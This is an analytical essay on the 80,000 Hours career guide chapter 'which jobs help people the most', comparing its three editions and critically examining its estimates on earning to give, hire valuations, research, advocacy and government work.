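# Which Jobs Help People the Most: The 80,000 Hours Career Guide Chapter

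## What the chapter says and how it compares careers

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it in Oxford in November 2011. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Todd wrote the organisation's career guide and self-published it as a book in 2016. 80,000 Hours rewrote the guide in 2023, and Penguin Random House published Todd's latest revision in May 2026.

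The guide's chapter on which jobs help people the most currently recommends five "approaches": earning to give (taking a better-paid job that does no significant harm in order to donate much of the extra pay), communicating ideas, research, government and policy, and building organisations. Todd begins the chapter by explaining why medicine, teaching and social work are not on the list.

### Superman's mistake

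All three editions open with Superman, who Todd thinks may be the most underused talent in fiction. He spent his life fighting crime one case at a time, but with his speed he could have vaccinated everyone in the world, wiped out most infectious disease and saved hundreds of millions of lives.

In the 2016 book *80,000 Hours*, Todd aimed the joke at graduates who picture themselves as doctors or teachers. He wrote that these jobs may not suit their skills and can often help only a limited number of people at once. He contrasted them with the work of Karl Landsteiner, the Nobel Prize winner whose discovery of blood groups made hundreds of millions of operations possible, far more than he could have carried out himself. The 2023 edition, 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs help people the most?*, kept the examples of doctors and teachers. The 2026 edition, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*,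 has a gentler opening that names no profession and mentions only idealistic graduates who want to help the people right in front of them.

Landsteiner is a selective example, since he is one of the researchers whose work succeeded. A medical student who chooses research over surgery has a small chance of a result like his, and will most likely achieve something much more modest. So the comparison is a good reason to consider indirect ways of helping, but it can't show that a given doctor would do more good elsewhere. That would require some idea of how much good a doctor adds.

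### Counterfactual impact

On EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd estimated that a doctor in the UK saves about one life for every ten years of work, give or take an order of magnitude. He argued that health care has added only a couple of years to life expectancy, and that most of the rise came from sanitation, public health and greater wealth. Doctors also share the credit for health care's contribution with nurses, hospitals and equipment. The first doctors in a population greatly improve its health, but in rich countries an additional doctor now makes little difference. Medical schools also have a fixed number of places, so if one applicant stays away, another gets in. The school presumably picked the better candidate, so the first applicant's choice still matters a little, but the crucial operations would have gone ahead without them.

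Todd wants to measure counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. The 2026 edition gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The bystander revives the injured person but permanently damages their spine through poor technique, when the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. Although the bystander directly saved a life, their counterfactual impact was to cause a spinal injury. Todd's next example is the head of a government department who diverts money to a favourite programme. If that programme is worse than whatever the money would otherwise have funded, the department head has done harm.

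In the paramedics example, the reader knows what would have happened otherwise, but usually nobody sees the alternative. Todd's example on EconTalk was Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders on prison visits to frighten them out of crime. The participants offended less afterwards, and the people running the programme thought it worked. Researchers then ran trials and found that the programme had increased crime, because a control group that never visited a prison had improved more.

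We can't observe what would have happened if someone had chosen a different career, so their counterfactual impact is largely a guess about who else would have done the work, and when. Roberts asked about Jeff Bezos, supposing he had only made books cheaper and easier to buy. Todd answered that in a winner-takes-all market someone else would eventually have built the winning company, so the founder made it happen sooner, which may still be a large contribution at that scale.

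Roberts had a more basic worry, that this way of thinking favours whatever people can measure. He defended the value of a doctor who delivers bad news with empathy and a business that gives people meaningful work. Todd agreed that such things are good but replied that the scale of the world's largest problems matters more. Counterfactual reasoning can in principle count a doctor's kindness if the next applicant would have been brusque. But nobody has a figure for that kindness, so it will tend to be left out of a comparison made in multiples of ten.

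### Three factors, multiplied

To compare careers with one another, 80,000 Hours uses three factors. The first is how pressing the problem is, meaning how large, neglected and solvable. The others are how much the path lets a person contribute to solving it, and personal fit, or how well that person is likely to do in the job. 80,000 Hours' *This is your most important decision* has the same three, along with the claim that some of a reader's options probably have 10, 100 or even 1,000 times more impact than others. As a formula:

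expected impact = pressingness × contribution × personal fit

The 2026 edition gives the example of someone who finds a problem 100 times more pressing than their current one, and then a career that lets them contribute ten times as much to solving it. Their impact becomes 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as large. This calculation leaves the third factor at 1. If the person turned out to be a tenth as effective in the new field as in the old, their impact would be 100 times as large, which is still a huge gain but only a tenth of the original figure.

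80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* uses a smaller example to show why the factors are multiplied. If extra resources do three times as much good in one problem as in another, and a path allows three times the contribution, the result is nine times the impact. A score near zero on any factor greatly lowers the whole product. Multiplying is sound for pressingness and contribution. Pressingness is the good done per unit of useful work and contribution is the amount of useful work, so their product is the total good done, just as speed multiplied by time is distance.

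The difficulty is in the inputs. The rate must stay constant while the work is done, which is a reasonable assumption for one person joining a large problem but less so for someone who directs a large share of the money in a small field. Fit and contribution overlap, since someone who is bad at research will not contribute much through it, so a careless reader could count the same strength twice. The factors may also be negatively correlated. If newcomers tend to be least useful on the most pressing problems, multiplying the average of each factor overstates the average result.

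Selection can also inflate the estimates, because a reader who picks the highest of dozens will tend to pick one that is too high. 80,000 Hours concedes much of this in the same article. It mentions regression to the mean and says that an option is often not better on every factor, because people may be less confident about their fit with a new problem area. It concludes that people can often find a path with 10 times the impact of their current plan, and sometimes more than 100 times. The figure of 1,000 times was calculated for a hypothetical case, not measured. Most of it comes from the factor of 100 for the choice of problem, and the argument for differences of that size is in an earlier part of the guide.

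### How the editions differ

The method has barely moved in ten years, but the list of approaches has.

| | 2016 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the guide | Chapter 4 | Part 6 | Part 6 |
| Approaches | Earning to give, advocacy, research, direct work | Earning to give, communicating ideas, research, government and policy, building organisations | The same five as in 2023 |
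| Politics and policy jobs | Under advocacy | Separate approach | Separate approach |
| Working for a charity | Under direct work | Under building organisations | Under building organisations |
| Factors in the choice | Problem, contribution, fit | The same three, plus fit with other personal goals | The same three, with pay and location as further personal criteria |

In 2016, Todd defined advocacy broadly. He included politicians, civil servants, journalists, grant-makers at large foundations, and even management consultants, on the grounds that they meet influential people. Giving government its own heading later was mostly a reorganization of the categories.

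"Direct work" has not been one of the approaches since 2023, but many of its examples survive under "building organisations", including a lawyer who volunteers at a soup kitchen when an hour or two of salary would pay several other people to do the work. The emphasis is now on making a good organisation larger or more effective. All three editions also include a teacher who might develop new teaching methods (research), tell students about pressing problems (advocacy, later communicating ideas) or tutor privately in order to donate more (earning to give). The teaching itself is labelled "direct impact" in every edition, although that label corresponded to one of the four approaches only in 2016 and has matched none of the five since 2023.

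Clearer Thinking's *80,000 Hours* (2016), a recommendation from June of that year, shows that the guide was already online, although 80,000 Hours has since dated the book to 2017. The guide remained the organisation's main content until 2019. That April, 80,000 Hours released a "key ideas" page, which put more weight on specific problems and career paths than on general advice, and the key ideas series replaced the guide. By 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* (2022), the series had four factors instead of three, with contribution split into the effectiveness of the solution and "leverage", the amount of money, attention or skill that a person can direct towards it.

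The old guide stayed on the website throughout, and readers evidently preferred it. 80,000 Hours found that the switch had reduced the time people spent on the site more than it expected. Its user survey also suggested that people who changed careers were more likely to have found and used the older, chattier guide. So 80,000 Hours updated the advice, kept the tone, put the new version online in May 2023 and formally launched it that September.

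### Whether the chapter ranks careers

The 2026 edition of the chapter does not give a full ranking of careers. Its one firm comparison is between earning to give and the other four approaches. Todd treats earning to give as a baseline that many people could reach, saving perhaps 100 lives or more, but he says most readers could do more good through one of the other approaches. In 2023, 80,000 Hours said that only about 10% of the people it advises one-on-one should earn to give.

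Todd does not rank the other four approaches. He tells readers to think of two or three specific paths within each and to ask, above all, which would fit them best. The choice also depends on what the problem needs. For example, almost everyone has heard of breast cancer, so another awareness campaign would achieve little, while skilled researchers would probably achieve more. He also suggests comparing paths with rough estimates. People drawn to earning to give can estimate their future donations, those considering a nonprofit or research group can ask how much in donations it would give up to have them, and communicators can guess how many people they would reach and move to action. He thinks some paths may come out more than ten times ahead of others.

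80,000 Hours used to compare careers more boldly. *In which career can you make the most difference?*, an article from its early years, gave a ranked list of options after two years of research and coaching just over 100 people. In the 2016 edition, Todd still thought advocacy was typically better than earning to give, because everyone competes for money but few people compete to spread good ideas. The organisation has also ranked careers outside the guide, in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, which ends with ten "priority paths".

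I think the method justifies leaving the order open. If fit multiplies everything else, and people differ greatly in how well they do a given job, no ranking of approaches will hold for everyone. The baseline claim is the exception, and it depends on who "most readers" are. 80,000 Hours wrote the 2023 guide for the roughly 100,000 young adults in the English-speaking world it considers most likely to have high-impact careers. For someone with fewer options, earning to give may well be the best of the five approaches.

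### Readers and career changes

According to 80,000 Hours, the first book reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hopes to reach about 200,000 within two years. The organisation credits the guide with hundreds of career plan changes, "if not thousands". In 2016, Todd reported that over a thousand people had significantly changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours' advice as a whole.

These are the organisation's own counts, and they have no comparison group. Without one, encouraging figures can mislead, as Scared Straight's before-and-after figures did. Students who look for advice on doing good with a career are already inclined to change plans, and some of those counted would have ended up in the same jobs without the guide. The 2023 survey result has the same weakness, since people about to change careers have more reason than others to read a career guide.

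## Earning to give or working for a nonprofit

Earning to give made 80,000 Hours known, and the chapter still compares the other approaches with it. The 2026 edition defines it as taking a job whose direct effect is neutral or slightly positive, earning more than one otherwise would have, and donating a large fraction of the extra to organisations one thinks are highly effective. The 2023 edition put the usual donation at 20–50% of total salary. The job doesn't have to be in banking or technology. The 2016 edition noted that the top tenth of plumbers earned over $89,000 a year.

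The argument for earning to give is that some organisations have plenty of keen applicants but too little money to hire them. A donor can fund those applicants' work, and because salaries vary so much, one well-paid donor can sometimes fund several people. Americans who earn between $100,000 and $200,000 donate 2.6% of their income on average, so someone else in the donor's job would probably have kept nearly all of the money. A donor who changes their mind about which problem matters most can also easily send the next donation elsewhere, while an employee would have to change jobs.

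Earning to give works only if the organisation receiving the donation is short of money. If it has money in the bank but can't find a suitable manager, another donation does little to help. Most of the dispute over earning to give has been about how many of the best organisations are short of staff rather than money.

### The Google engineer

All three editions include the story of Jeff and Julia, a couple from Boston. Jeff was a research technician who retrained as a software engineer and got a job at Google. The couple then earned more than twice as much as before and began giving away about half of their income.

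The chapter compares Jeff's salary, $250,000 at 2012 rates, with the $65,000 paid to the chief executive of a nonprofit. If Jeff gives away half his salary, he keeps $125,000, about 1.9 times the chief executive's pay, and his donation covers nearly two such salaries.

The comparison leaves out tax and a charity's costs other than salaries. The $65,000 figure also suits a fairly small charity. In the pay survey the chapter cites, nearly half of large nonprofits paid their chief executive more than $150,000, so Jeff's donation would not have covered one such salary. His alternative at the time was a job as a research technician, not running a charity.

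The 2016 edition rated the direct impact of Jeff's work at Google as "positive", mentioning Maps and Gmail. Later editions call it "neutral", which is Jeff's own guess. The example still shows that an engineer can pay for someone else's work and live comfortably. But funding two salaries would only provide two good chief executives if enough good candidates were available.

### Lives saved by a tenth of a salary

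80,000 Hours has estimated how many lives people who stay in an ordinary graduate job could save by giving 10% of their pay to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. The estimate fell by more than half between editions. Neither edition shows the full calculation, but readers can work out the cost per life by assuming that the donor gives for 40 years, the career length behind the organisation's name.

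| | 2016 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Average graduate pay per year | $68,000 | $77,000 |
| 10% of pay over 40 years | $272,000 | $308,000 |
| Lives saved | almost 100 | about 40 |
| Implied cost per life | about $2,700 | about $7,700 |

Pay went up, so the fall comes entirely from a higher cost per life. The 2016 figure roughly matches the $3,000 the book quoted from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The 2023 edition's "about 40" is cautious by its own numbers. A note there says GiveWell's estimates have ranged from $1,000 to $10,000 and are typically $3,000 to $5,000, and that typical range would give about 60 to 100 lives. Even 40 is about ten times the four or so lives that Todd credits to a doctor's whole career.

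Saving 100 lives, the chapter's baseline for earning to give, would cost $770,000 at $7,700 a life. That is a quarter of what the average graduate earns in 40 years, so the baseline fits someone who earns to give but is too high for someone who gives a tenth of average pay. Jeff, who gives $125,000 a year, would reach $770,000 in a little over six years.

The choice of charity matters as much as the amount. The 2023 edition opens its case with Elton John, whose foundation fights HIV/AIDS. A note gives a guess that his spending saved a life for about $50,000, roughly ten times what GiveWell's top charities need to save one.

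### Building organisations

80,000 Hours says that many charity jobs achieve little, because the programme doesn't work or because someone almost as good would happily take the post. Its case for nonprofit jobs applies only to those that avoid these problems.

One of them is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns against lead in paint in poorer countries. Clare Donaldson joined as its third employee and helped manage programmes that showed governments and manufacturers in 16 countries how much lead was in the paint on sale. Malawi began to enforce its existing limits, and by 2024 its paint market was almost free of lead. The 2026 edition credits this to Donaldson's work, though she had colleagues on a team that still has fewer than 30 people. The edition also quotes an estimate that every $1.66 donated to the project keeps one child from high lead exposure, which is as good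 a reason to fund the project as to join it.

In other cases, money was available before there was a charity to fund. The 2016 edition described large foundations that wanted to pay for proven health programmes but could not find enough of them. Joey and Kate, who had been raising funds for charities, spent six months looking for a gap. They settled on sending text messages to remind parents in India about vaccinations, and raised $200,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. Another donor would have added little, because the foundations lacked someone to run the programme.

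Companies can help people too. Sendwave, for example, lets African migrants send money home for a fee of 3%, where Western Union charged 10%. The 2026 edition adds a recommendation to improve a very good organisation rather than rescue a struggling one, because making a group of 100 people several per cent more efficient is like hiring several more staff.

### What employers said a hire was worth

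80,000 Hours asked employers to put a monetary value on their staff so that it could compare a job with a donation. The 2026 edition reports that organisations "often gave figures in the hundreds of thousands per year" for keeping key people. It concludes that being a key employee at such an organisation is probably better than earning to give.

Figures of this size go back to two surveys of leaders in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked 38 people, from 17 organisations and a handful of other places, how much money would make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for a further three years. The median was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked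 37 people a similar question, and the medians rose to $450,000 and $3 million.

Those sums cover three years. Per year, a junior hire was worth about $83,000 in the first survey and $150,000 in the second, and a senior hire about $333,000 and $1 million. Jeff's $125,000 donation falls between the two junior figures, so donating was the better choice than a junior post by the first survey's figures but not by the second's. A senior post was better than donating by both surveys' figures.

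Individual answers varied widely, with the middle 80% for a junior hire in 2018 ranging from $60,000 to $3.2 million. Respondents answered quickly, and some had seen the previous year's results. Three of the 37 worked at 80,000 Hours. The organisation said it had little confidence in the numbers and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. Its later article *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* lists four explanations for the high figures, the first being that the estimates might be wrong. The 2026 edition repeats the figures without these warnings.

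In 2018, leaders also rated the lack of suitable staff as a greater limit on their work than the lack of money, at 2.8 against 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2017, the median respondent thought that doubling the pool of applicants would let their organisation do 40% more good, against 28% for doubling its funding. It is fairly safe to say that these leaders felt shorter of people than of money, but the dollar figures are much less reliable.

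### Why the last hire is worth more than the next

The most damaging objection is that the surveys put a monetary value on a recent hire when they should have valued an applicant. A recent hire has already been selected and trained and has won colleagues' trust, while an applicant may not work out.

80,000 Hours conceded the point in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018). The organisations surveyed mostly had fewer than 30 staff and could take on only a few newcomers a year. Senior staff had to spend time finding and training them, and one bad hire could undo the work of several good ones. An organisation with more money than it could use might also name a huge sum for an employee, more because extra donations meant little to it than because the employee was especially valuable.

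In the comments, the question's author explained that managers can judge a past hire more reliably than they can predict a future one, but agreed that the wording was "probably a mistake". A reader asked why someone with a job offer should use these numbers at all, since most of the training and risk still lay ahead. The author thought that about half the burden of hiring was over by then, and added that a donation meant to fund a new post brings the same burden. The reader answered that donations don't have to fund new posts, since the money could raise salaries or go on to other groups. I think the reader's argument is stronger, at least for organisations that can't grow any faster.

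An applicant's contribution also depends on the runner-up. Suppose an organisation values its best candidate at $300,000 a year and the next best at $260,000. By taking the job, the best candidate adds $40,000, plus whatever good the runner-up goes on to do elsewhere. If the best candidate could have donated $100,000 from another job, the organisation might well be better off with the donation. 80,000 Hours made the same point in 2017, saying that an employer won't pay much extra for someone only marginally better. The chapter suggests asking the organisation directly, which at least gives a dollar value for the applicant in question.

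### "Talent gaps" and rejected applicants

Many readers took "talent gap" to mean that jobs were going unfilled. One of them, writing under a pseudonym in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, had applied for 20 positions in 12 months and received no offer. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the small number of openings. 80,000 Hours estimated that the surveyed organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in total in a year.

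A misunderstanding like this hurts the applicant. One commenter on the 2018 post imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who gives up a promising career because the movement says it needs good people, then spends a long time applying and ends up worse off. The commenter wanted employers to publish the number of applicants per place.

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note added to both surveys that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it now thought it more useful to name the specific skills in short supply for each problem. The 2018 survey had already done this. Leaders most wanted generalist researchers and people with experience in operations and management, and hardly anyone asked for more philosophers. A field can be short of experienced managers even when many able graduates are applying for jobs.

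In a later forum discussion, *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, one commenter disputed that the missing skills are rare, arguing that most of these jobs involve ordinary business functions, such as marketing and fundraising, which most applicants could do well enough. If that is right, employers are being too picky, and it matters little which candidate gets the job.

### From Google to pandemic detection

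In 2022 Jeff left Google and joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater to catch a pandemic early. He first wrote code and analysed data, but the management skills he had picked up at a large company turned out to be more useful, and he now leads the project. The couple planned to keep giving over 30% of their income, though they expected most of their impact to come from his work.

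According to the 2026 edition, Jeff thinks he does much more good there than he would by donating to the same organisation, because it needs staff far more than money. He had also doubted for years that anyone could measure progress on threats to humanity's survival, but then became convinced that work on pandemics could be well grounded. So part of any gain comes from switching causes, which he could also have done as a donor.

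His years at Google were also useful, because they funded a decade of donations and gave him the experience that got him promoted. A graduate who applied to the same project straight from university would not have made those donations or had that experience.

### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours pulled back from earning to give long before Jeff did. In July 2015, MacAskill wrote a post on the 80,000 Hours blog to correct the impression that the organisation mainly promoted it. He had asked four members of the team, himself included, what proportion of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. The answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. He admitted that the organisation had led with the idea as a marketing strategy, and regretted not foreseeing how strongly people would continue to associate the two.

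His main reason was that money had become easier to find. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of it over the following 30 to 40 years, and some individual donors could already pay several salaries each. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were putting millions into AI safety research, which had been extremely niche a couple of years earlier. At about the same time, Todd guessed that 10% was the right share. He thought the highest-earning tenth of the movement might eventually make around $1 million a year each, enough for each of them to fund about ten people.

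Hurford replied in August with *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015). He suggested a share closer to 50%, and possibly as high as 80%, partly because each person working at these organisations created so many opportunities to donate. His estimate was for the movement as a whole, whereas MacAskill had asked about the next graduate to choose a career. MacAskill also acknowledged that the share should be higher for anyone who thinks cash transfers to the very poor are among the best ways to help, since those can absorb a lot of money.

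The 2023 figure of about 10% covers the people 80,000 Hours advises individually. They had sought out careers advice, so they are a different group from the graduates in MacAskill's question, and the small further drop may not reflect a change of view.

The 2018 survey gives some idea of how scarce people seemed in AI safety. Respondents estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Money was plentiful then, but it came from a few very rich donors, and the balance between money and people could shift quickly if one of them stopped giving.

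More recent surveys have drawn few responses. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders about funding and hiring, and a shorter version sent to other organisations drew only seven replies. In 2025 applicants were still hearing that they had lost out to hundreds of others, while some employers complained that suitable people weren't applying. Employers had the most trouble finding candidates with both professional experience and knowledge of the field, such as AI or biosecurity. The 2026 edition still says that many organisations lack talent more than funding. It recommends earning to give mainly to people who suit a well-paid career and don't suit the other approaches, or whose chosen cause has few donors.

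### Harmful industries

Many of the best-paid jobs are in industries that critics think do harm, an objection Pete Mills raised in the *Oxford Left Review* in 2012. One answer is that if a graduate turns down a job at a bank, someone else will take it and most of the harm will happen anyway, but the replacement is unlikely to give away half their salary. MacAskill developed this argument in a 2014 journal article, *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give* recommends as a survey of the case for the approach.

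The 2016 edition went a little further and suggested that a conscientious person who replaces an indifferent one may improve the industry. That is possible, but the bank presumably hires the candidate it expects to do the job better, and if the job is harmful, a better employee may do more harm.

Later editions put little weight on replaceability. They tell readers not to take a job that causes significant harm, even if the donations seem to outweigh it, and say that most people who earn to give do neutral or mildly useful work, such as surgery or engineering for Google Maps. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, likewise told his followers to gain all they could without hurting their neighbour. The 2026 edition tells readers who think every well-paid job is harmful that earning to give probably isn't for them, and adds in a note that Engels managed a factory to fund Marx's research.

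### Commitment and character

A graduate may also plan to give away half their salary and end up spending it. 80,000 Hours has become steadily less confident that donors will keep to their plans. In 2016 it knew of nobody who had given up their plans to donate. In 2023 it said that "surprisingly few (that we know of)" had done so. The 2026 edition calls this "a real risk" and says that people it advised have spent more than they expected to when they were students, though they have continued to make large donations. It recommends spending time with other donors and making a public pledge through Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income. The evidence comes from people who stayed in touch, so it may undercount those who stopped giving, since they have little reason to tell their former careers adviser.

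David Brooks argued in the *New York Times* in 2013 that daily work changes the person who does it, so someone who enters finance only to fight malaria may gradually come to care about what their colleagues care about. A pledge protects the donations but doesn't prevent this change in the donor's character. The 2023 edition comes closest to an answer when it warns that power corrupts and expresses most concern about people who try to earn as much as possible to the exclusion of everything else. It recommends that anyone who becomes very rich set up a board and find advisers who can keep them in check.

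### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried's case did the most damage to earning to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving his fortune away. He had tens of billions of dollars at one point, and 80,000 Hours had featured him on its website as a good example. But FTX had taken billions from its customers' deposits to bail out a linked hedge fund, and both firms collapsed when this came out.

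The 2023 edition, written while Sam Bankman-Fried was facing charges, has a long passage on power and corruption. In it, 80,000 Hours says it felt "betrayed and shaken" and was ashamed of having promoted him. A note discloses that he had donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career, and that FTX had given money to the group of charities 80,000 Hours belonged to. The 2026 edition moves the story into its answers to objections, reports his 25-year prison sentence and leaves out the donations. It says that nobody knows exactly why he did it, and suggests ordinary pride and recklessness. If he thought that giving more money away justified fraud, it argues, he was wrong even on his own terms, because he was always likely to be caught, and the fraud destroyed the fortune and hurt the causes he supported as well as his customers.

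Neither edition recommends anything like what Sam Bankman-Fried did, and his crimes are little evidence against an engineer giving away half a salary. But they do show that the rule against harmful jobs can fail when the harm is hidden. 80,000 Hours already advised against doing harm for the sake of donations when it held him up as an example.

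## Research, spreading ideas and government work

Todd recommends research, communicating ideas and government work because each can allow one person to help far more people than they could by helping directly or paying others to help. His main examples are Alan Turing, who broke German codes, Viktor Zhdanov, who pressed for the eradication of smallpox, and Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market. Few readers will have careers like these, so his arguments also need to apply to people who achieve less.

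### Research

Once someone has made a discovery, everyone else can use it at almost no cost. David Nalin, for example, helped save millions of lives by giving water mixed with salt and sugar to patients with diarrhoea, and other doctors could copy him straight away.

The 2026 edition cites a UNESCO estimate of 1,420 full-time researchers per million people, or about 0.14% of the population. Todd reasons that if so few people account for a large part of progress, each must contribute a lot on average. He adds that markets underpay researchers because the benefits of their work usually arrive too late for researchers to profit through patents. Turing, for example, made no money from the computer, which is now a multitrillion-dollar industry. The problems Todd considers most pressing, such as preventing pandemics, also need new ideas.

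The argument is weak where it infers from the small number of researchers that each contributes a lot. That inference gives the average contribution of existing researchers, but a reader needs to know what one more would add. Todd insists on this difference when he discusses doctors. If several people are close to the same discovery, an additional researcher only brings it forward a little.

Low commercial rewards don't prove that research is neglected either, since governments and universities pay for a great deal of it and scientists compete hard for prestige. In 2016 Todd argued that fundamental research should have more impact than applied research because it is harder to commercialise. By 2023 80,000 Hours thought it hard to say which did more good on average, and the 2026 edition omits the comparison.

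### Turing's ten million lives

Turing developed code-breaking machines that helped the Allies fight German U-boats. The 2016 and 2023 editions say he "may have saved" about 10 million lives, while the 2026 edition says he may have "played a major role" in saving them. The estimate assumes that his work brought D-Day forward by a year and that the Second World War killed about 10 million people a year.

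The one-year figure comes from a BBC article by B. J. Copeland, who wrote that the landings could have come perhaps a year or more later if Turing and his group had not weakened the U-boats. That estimate assumes the whole group failed. Turing's own counterfactual impact depends on how his colleagues would have managed without him. If they would have succeeded two months later, his work would have saved about 1.7 million lives by the same arithmetic.

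The arithmetic also assumes that delaying D-Day by a year would have lengthened the entire war by a year, at the same death rate, although Soviet armies were already pushing Germany back from the east. Todd's figure could easily be ten times too high, but even then Turing would have saved a million people.

### Who should do research

Todd recommends research mainly to people who would be very good at it, but he has lowered the threshold with each edition. In 2016 he said research was likely to be the highest-impact path for a reader who might be among the top 10% of researchers in a pressing problem area. The threshold was the top 20% in 2023 and is the top 25% in 2026. He also claims less now, calling research only "one of" such a reader's most impactful options. He doesn't explain the percentages in any edition.

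Meanwhile, the figures used to show how much researchers differ became more extreme. The 2016 and 2023 editions put the share of papers with more than 1,000 citations at 0.1%, which the 2026 edition corrects to 0.01%. The main text still says most papers get one citation, although a note cites a study in which 47% of articles had none. If outstanding papers are ten times rarer than Todd thought, the bar might have been expected to rise. Perhaps some pressing fields have so few people that a competent researcher can add a lot, but that argument is about shortages, and citation counts don't support it.

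Researchers also need managers and administrators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh trained in genomics and then managed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival. He later led a second group in Cambridge, and for a time he ran both. Todd believes the field would have moved much more slowly without him. These jobs are neither glamorous nor well paid, so capable people who understand the research are hard to find.

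### Persuading two people

Todd introduces communicating ideas by comparing earning to give with persuading two other people to do it, which he says probably does about twice as much good. In the 2016 version, the persuader also earned to give and persuaded only one friend, which again makes two donors.

This works only if the persuasion succeeds, the new donors give as much as the persuader would have, and they wouldn't have started anyway. Suppose someone has long conversations with ten friends, and one agrees to donate but had a 50% chance of starting anyway. The expected gain is half a donor. That is a good result for ten evenings of conversation, but a poor one if the persuader gave up their own donations to do it.

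People can also easily count the same credit twice. If Ben gives a charity $10,000 because Anna persuaded him, the donation required both of them, so each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of $10,000, even though the charity received only $10,000 in total. Anna may still have made the right choice, but a movement that adds up its members' claims will overstate its total impact.

According to the 2016 edition, articles on the news site Vox sent almost 10,000 views to GiveWell in one year and brought it 200 new donors, who had given just over $100,000 between them. That is one donor for every 50 views and about $500 per donor, so it would take 250 such donors to match the $125,000 that Jeff, the Google engineer, could give in a year. The donations were a good result for a few articles, but far less than two people would give if each donated half an engineer's salary.

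Todd argues more broadly that ideas spread quickly, and that hardly anyone makes much money from spreading important ones because commercial rewards go to whatever draws the largest audience. He adds that the most valuable ideas to spread are those few people accept yet, citing Martin Luther King's net favourability of −25% in 1966. Unpopularity alone is a poor guide to an idea's value, since most people also reject bad ideas.

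### Zhdanov and smallpox

Smallpox killed 300–500 million people in the twentieth century. Donald Henderson, who ran the World Health Organization's eradication programme, often gets the credit for ending the disease. Todd gives more credit to Zhdanov, the Soviet official who lobbied the organisation to start the programme. The programme already existed when Henderson joined, and it would probably have succeeded under someone else.

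Zhdanov deserves credit for preventing the deaths that a later start would have added. The disease's huge death toll doesn't measure his impact, because those people died before the campaign finished. A note in the 2026 edition implies about 5 million deaths a year in the early 1950s. Even if the toll had since dropped to 1 million a year, ending the disease five years sooner would have saved 5 million people.

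The number of years is uncertain. Todd thinks that without Zhdanov the campaign would have begun much later or possibly never. But he doesn't ask whether another official would have proposed it, though he does ask whether someone else could have done Henderson's job. Zhdanov was also a bureaucrat, so his story supports working in government as much as communicating ideas.

### A claim that later editions dropped

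In 2016, Todd claimed that advocacy, which then included politics, was typically better than earning to give, because he expected that many people could influence more money than they could donate. This fits poorly with his remark in the same passage that the best advocates reach millions while others struggle to persuade more than a few friends. If so, the average advocate may do more good than the average donor while the typical advocate does not. The later editions omit the claim. They also raise the standard for advocacy, from "a good fit" in 2016 to "exceptionally good" at communicating in 2026, while lowering the standard for researchers.

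### Government budgets

Governments spend enormous sums and can do things nobody else can, such as banning battery cages for hens. Todd argues that an official who makes a large budget go a couple of per cent further adds the equivalent of millions of dollars. The 2026 edition supports this with figures for the US federal government. The last column here is the product of the other two.

| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person per year | Number × budget |
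|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $1.61 trillion |
| Federal employees in Washington, DC | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $1.70 trillion |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $1.70 trillion |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $1.70 trillion |

Apart from rounding, every row multiplies out to the same $1.7 trillion. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills*, which contains the same table, explains that the organisation divided the discretionary federal budget by smaller and smaller groups. (Todd calls this the total budget in 2026, but the total is about $6.4 trillion.) So the table shows average spending per head, but not who controls the money. Appointees control an average of $425 million each only if the other 2.3 million employees control nothing.

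In a note, *Policy and political skills* acknowledges "substantial double-counting" and guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior staff. The 2026 edition prints the table without this warning. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) calls the figures more of an upper bound. It also gives the discretionary budget as $1.2 trillion, or $300 million per appointee, but its table has the same $425 million.

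Recent cuts to the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below political appointees, are a useful test of the method. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, the service's career members fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026. Dividing $1.7 trillion among the remaining members and 4,000 appointees raises the average from $142 million to about $173 million. This implies that each remaining manager gained $31 million of influence because their colleagues left, which is hard to believe.

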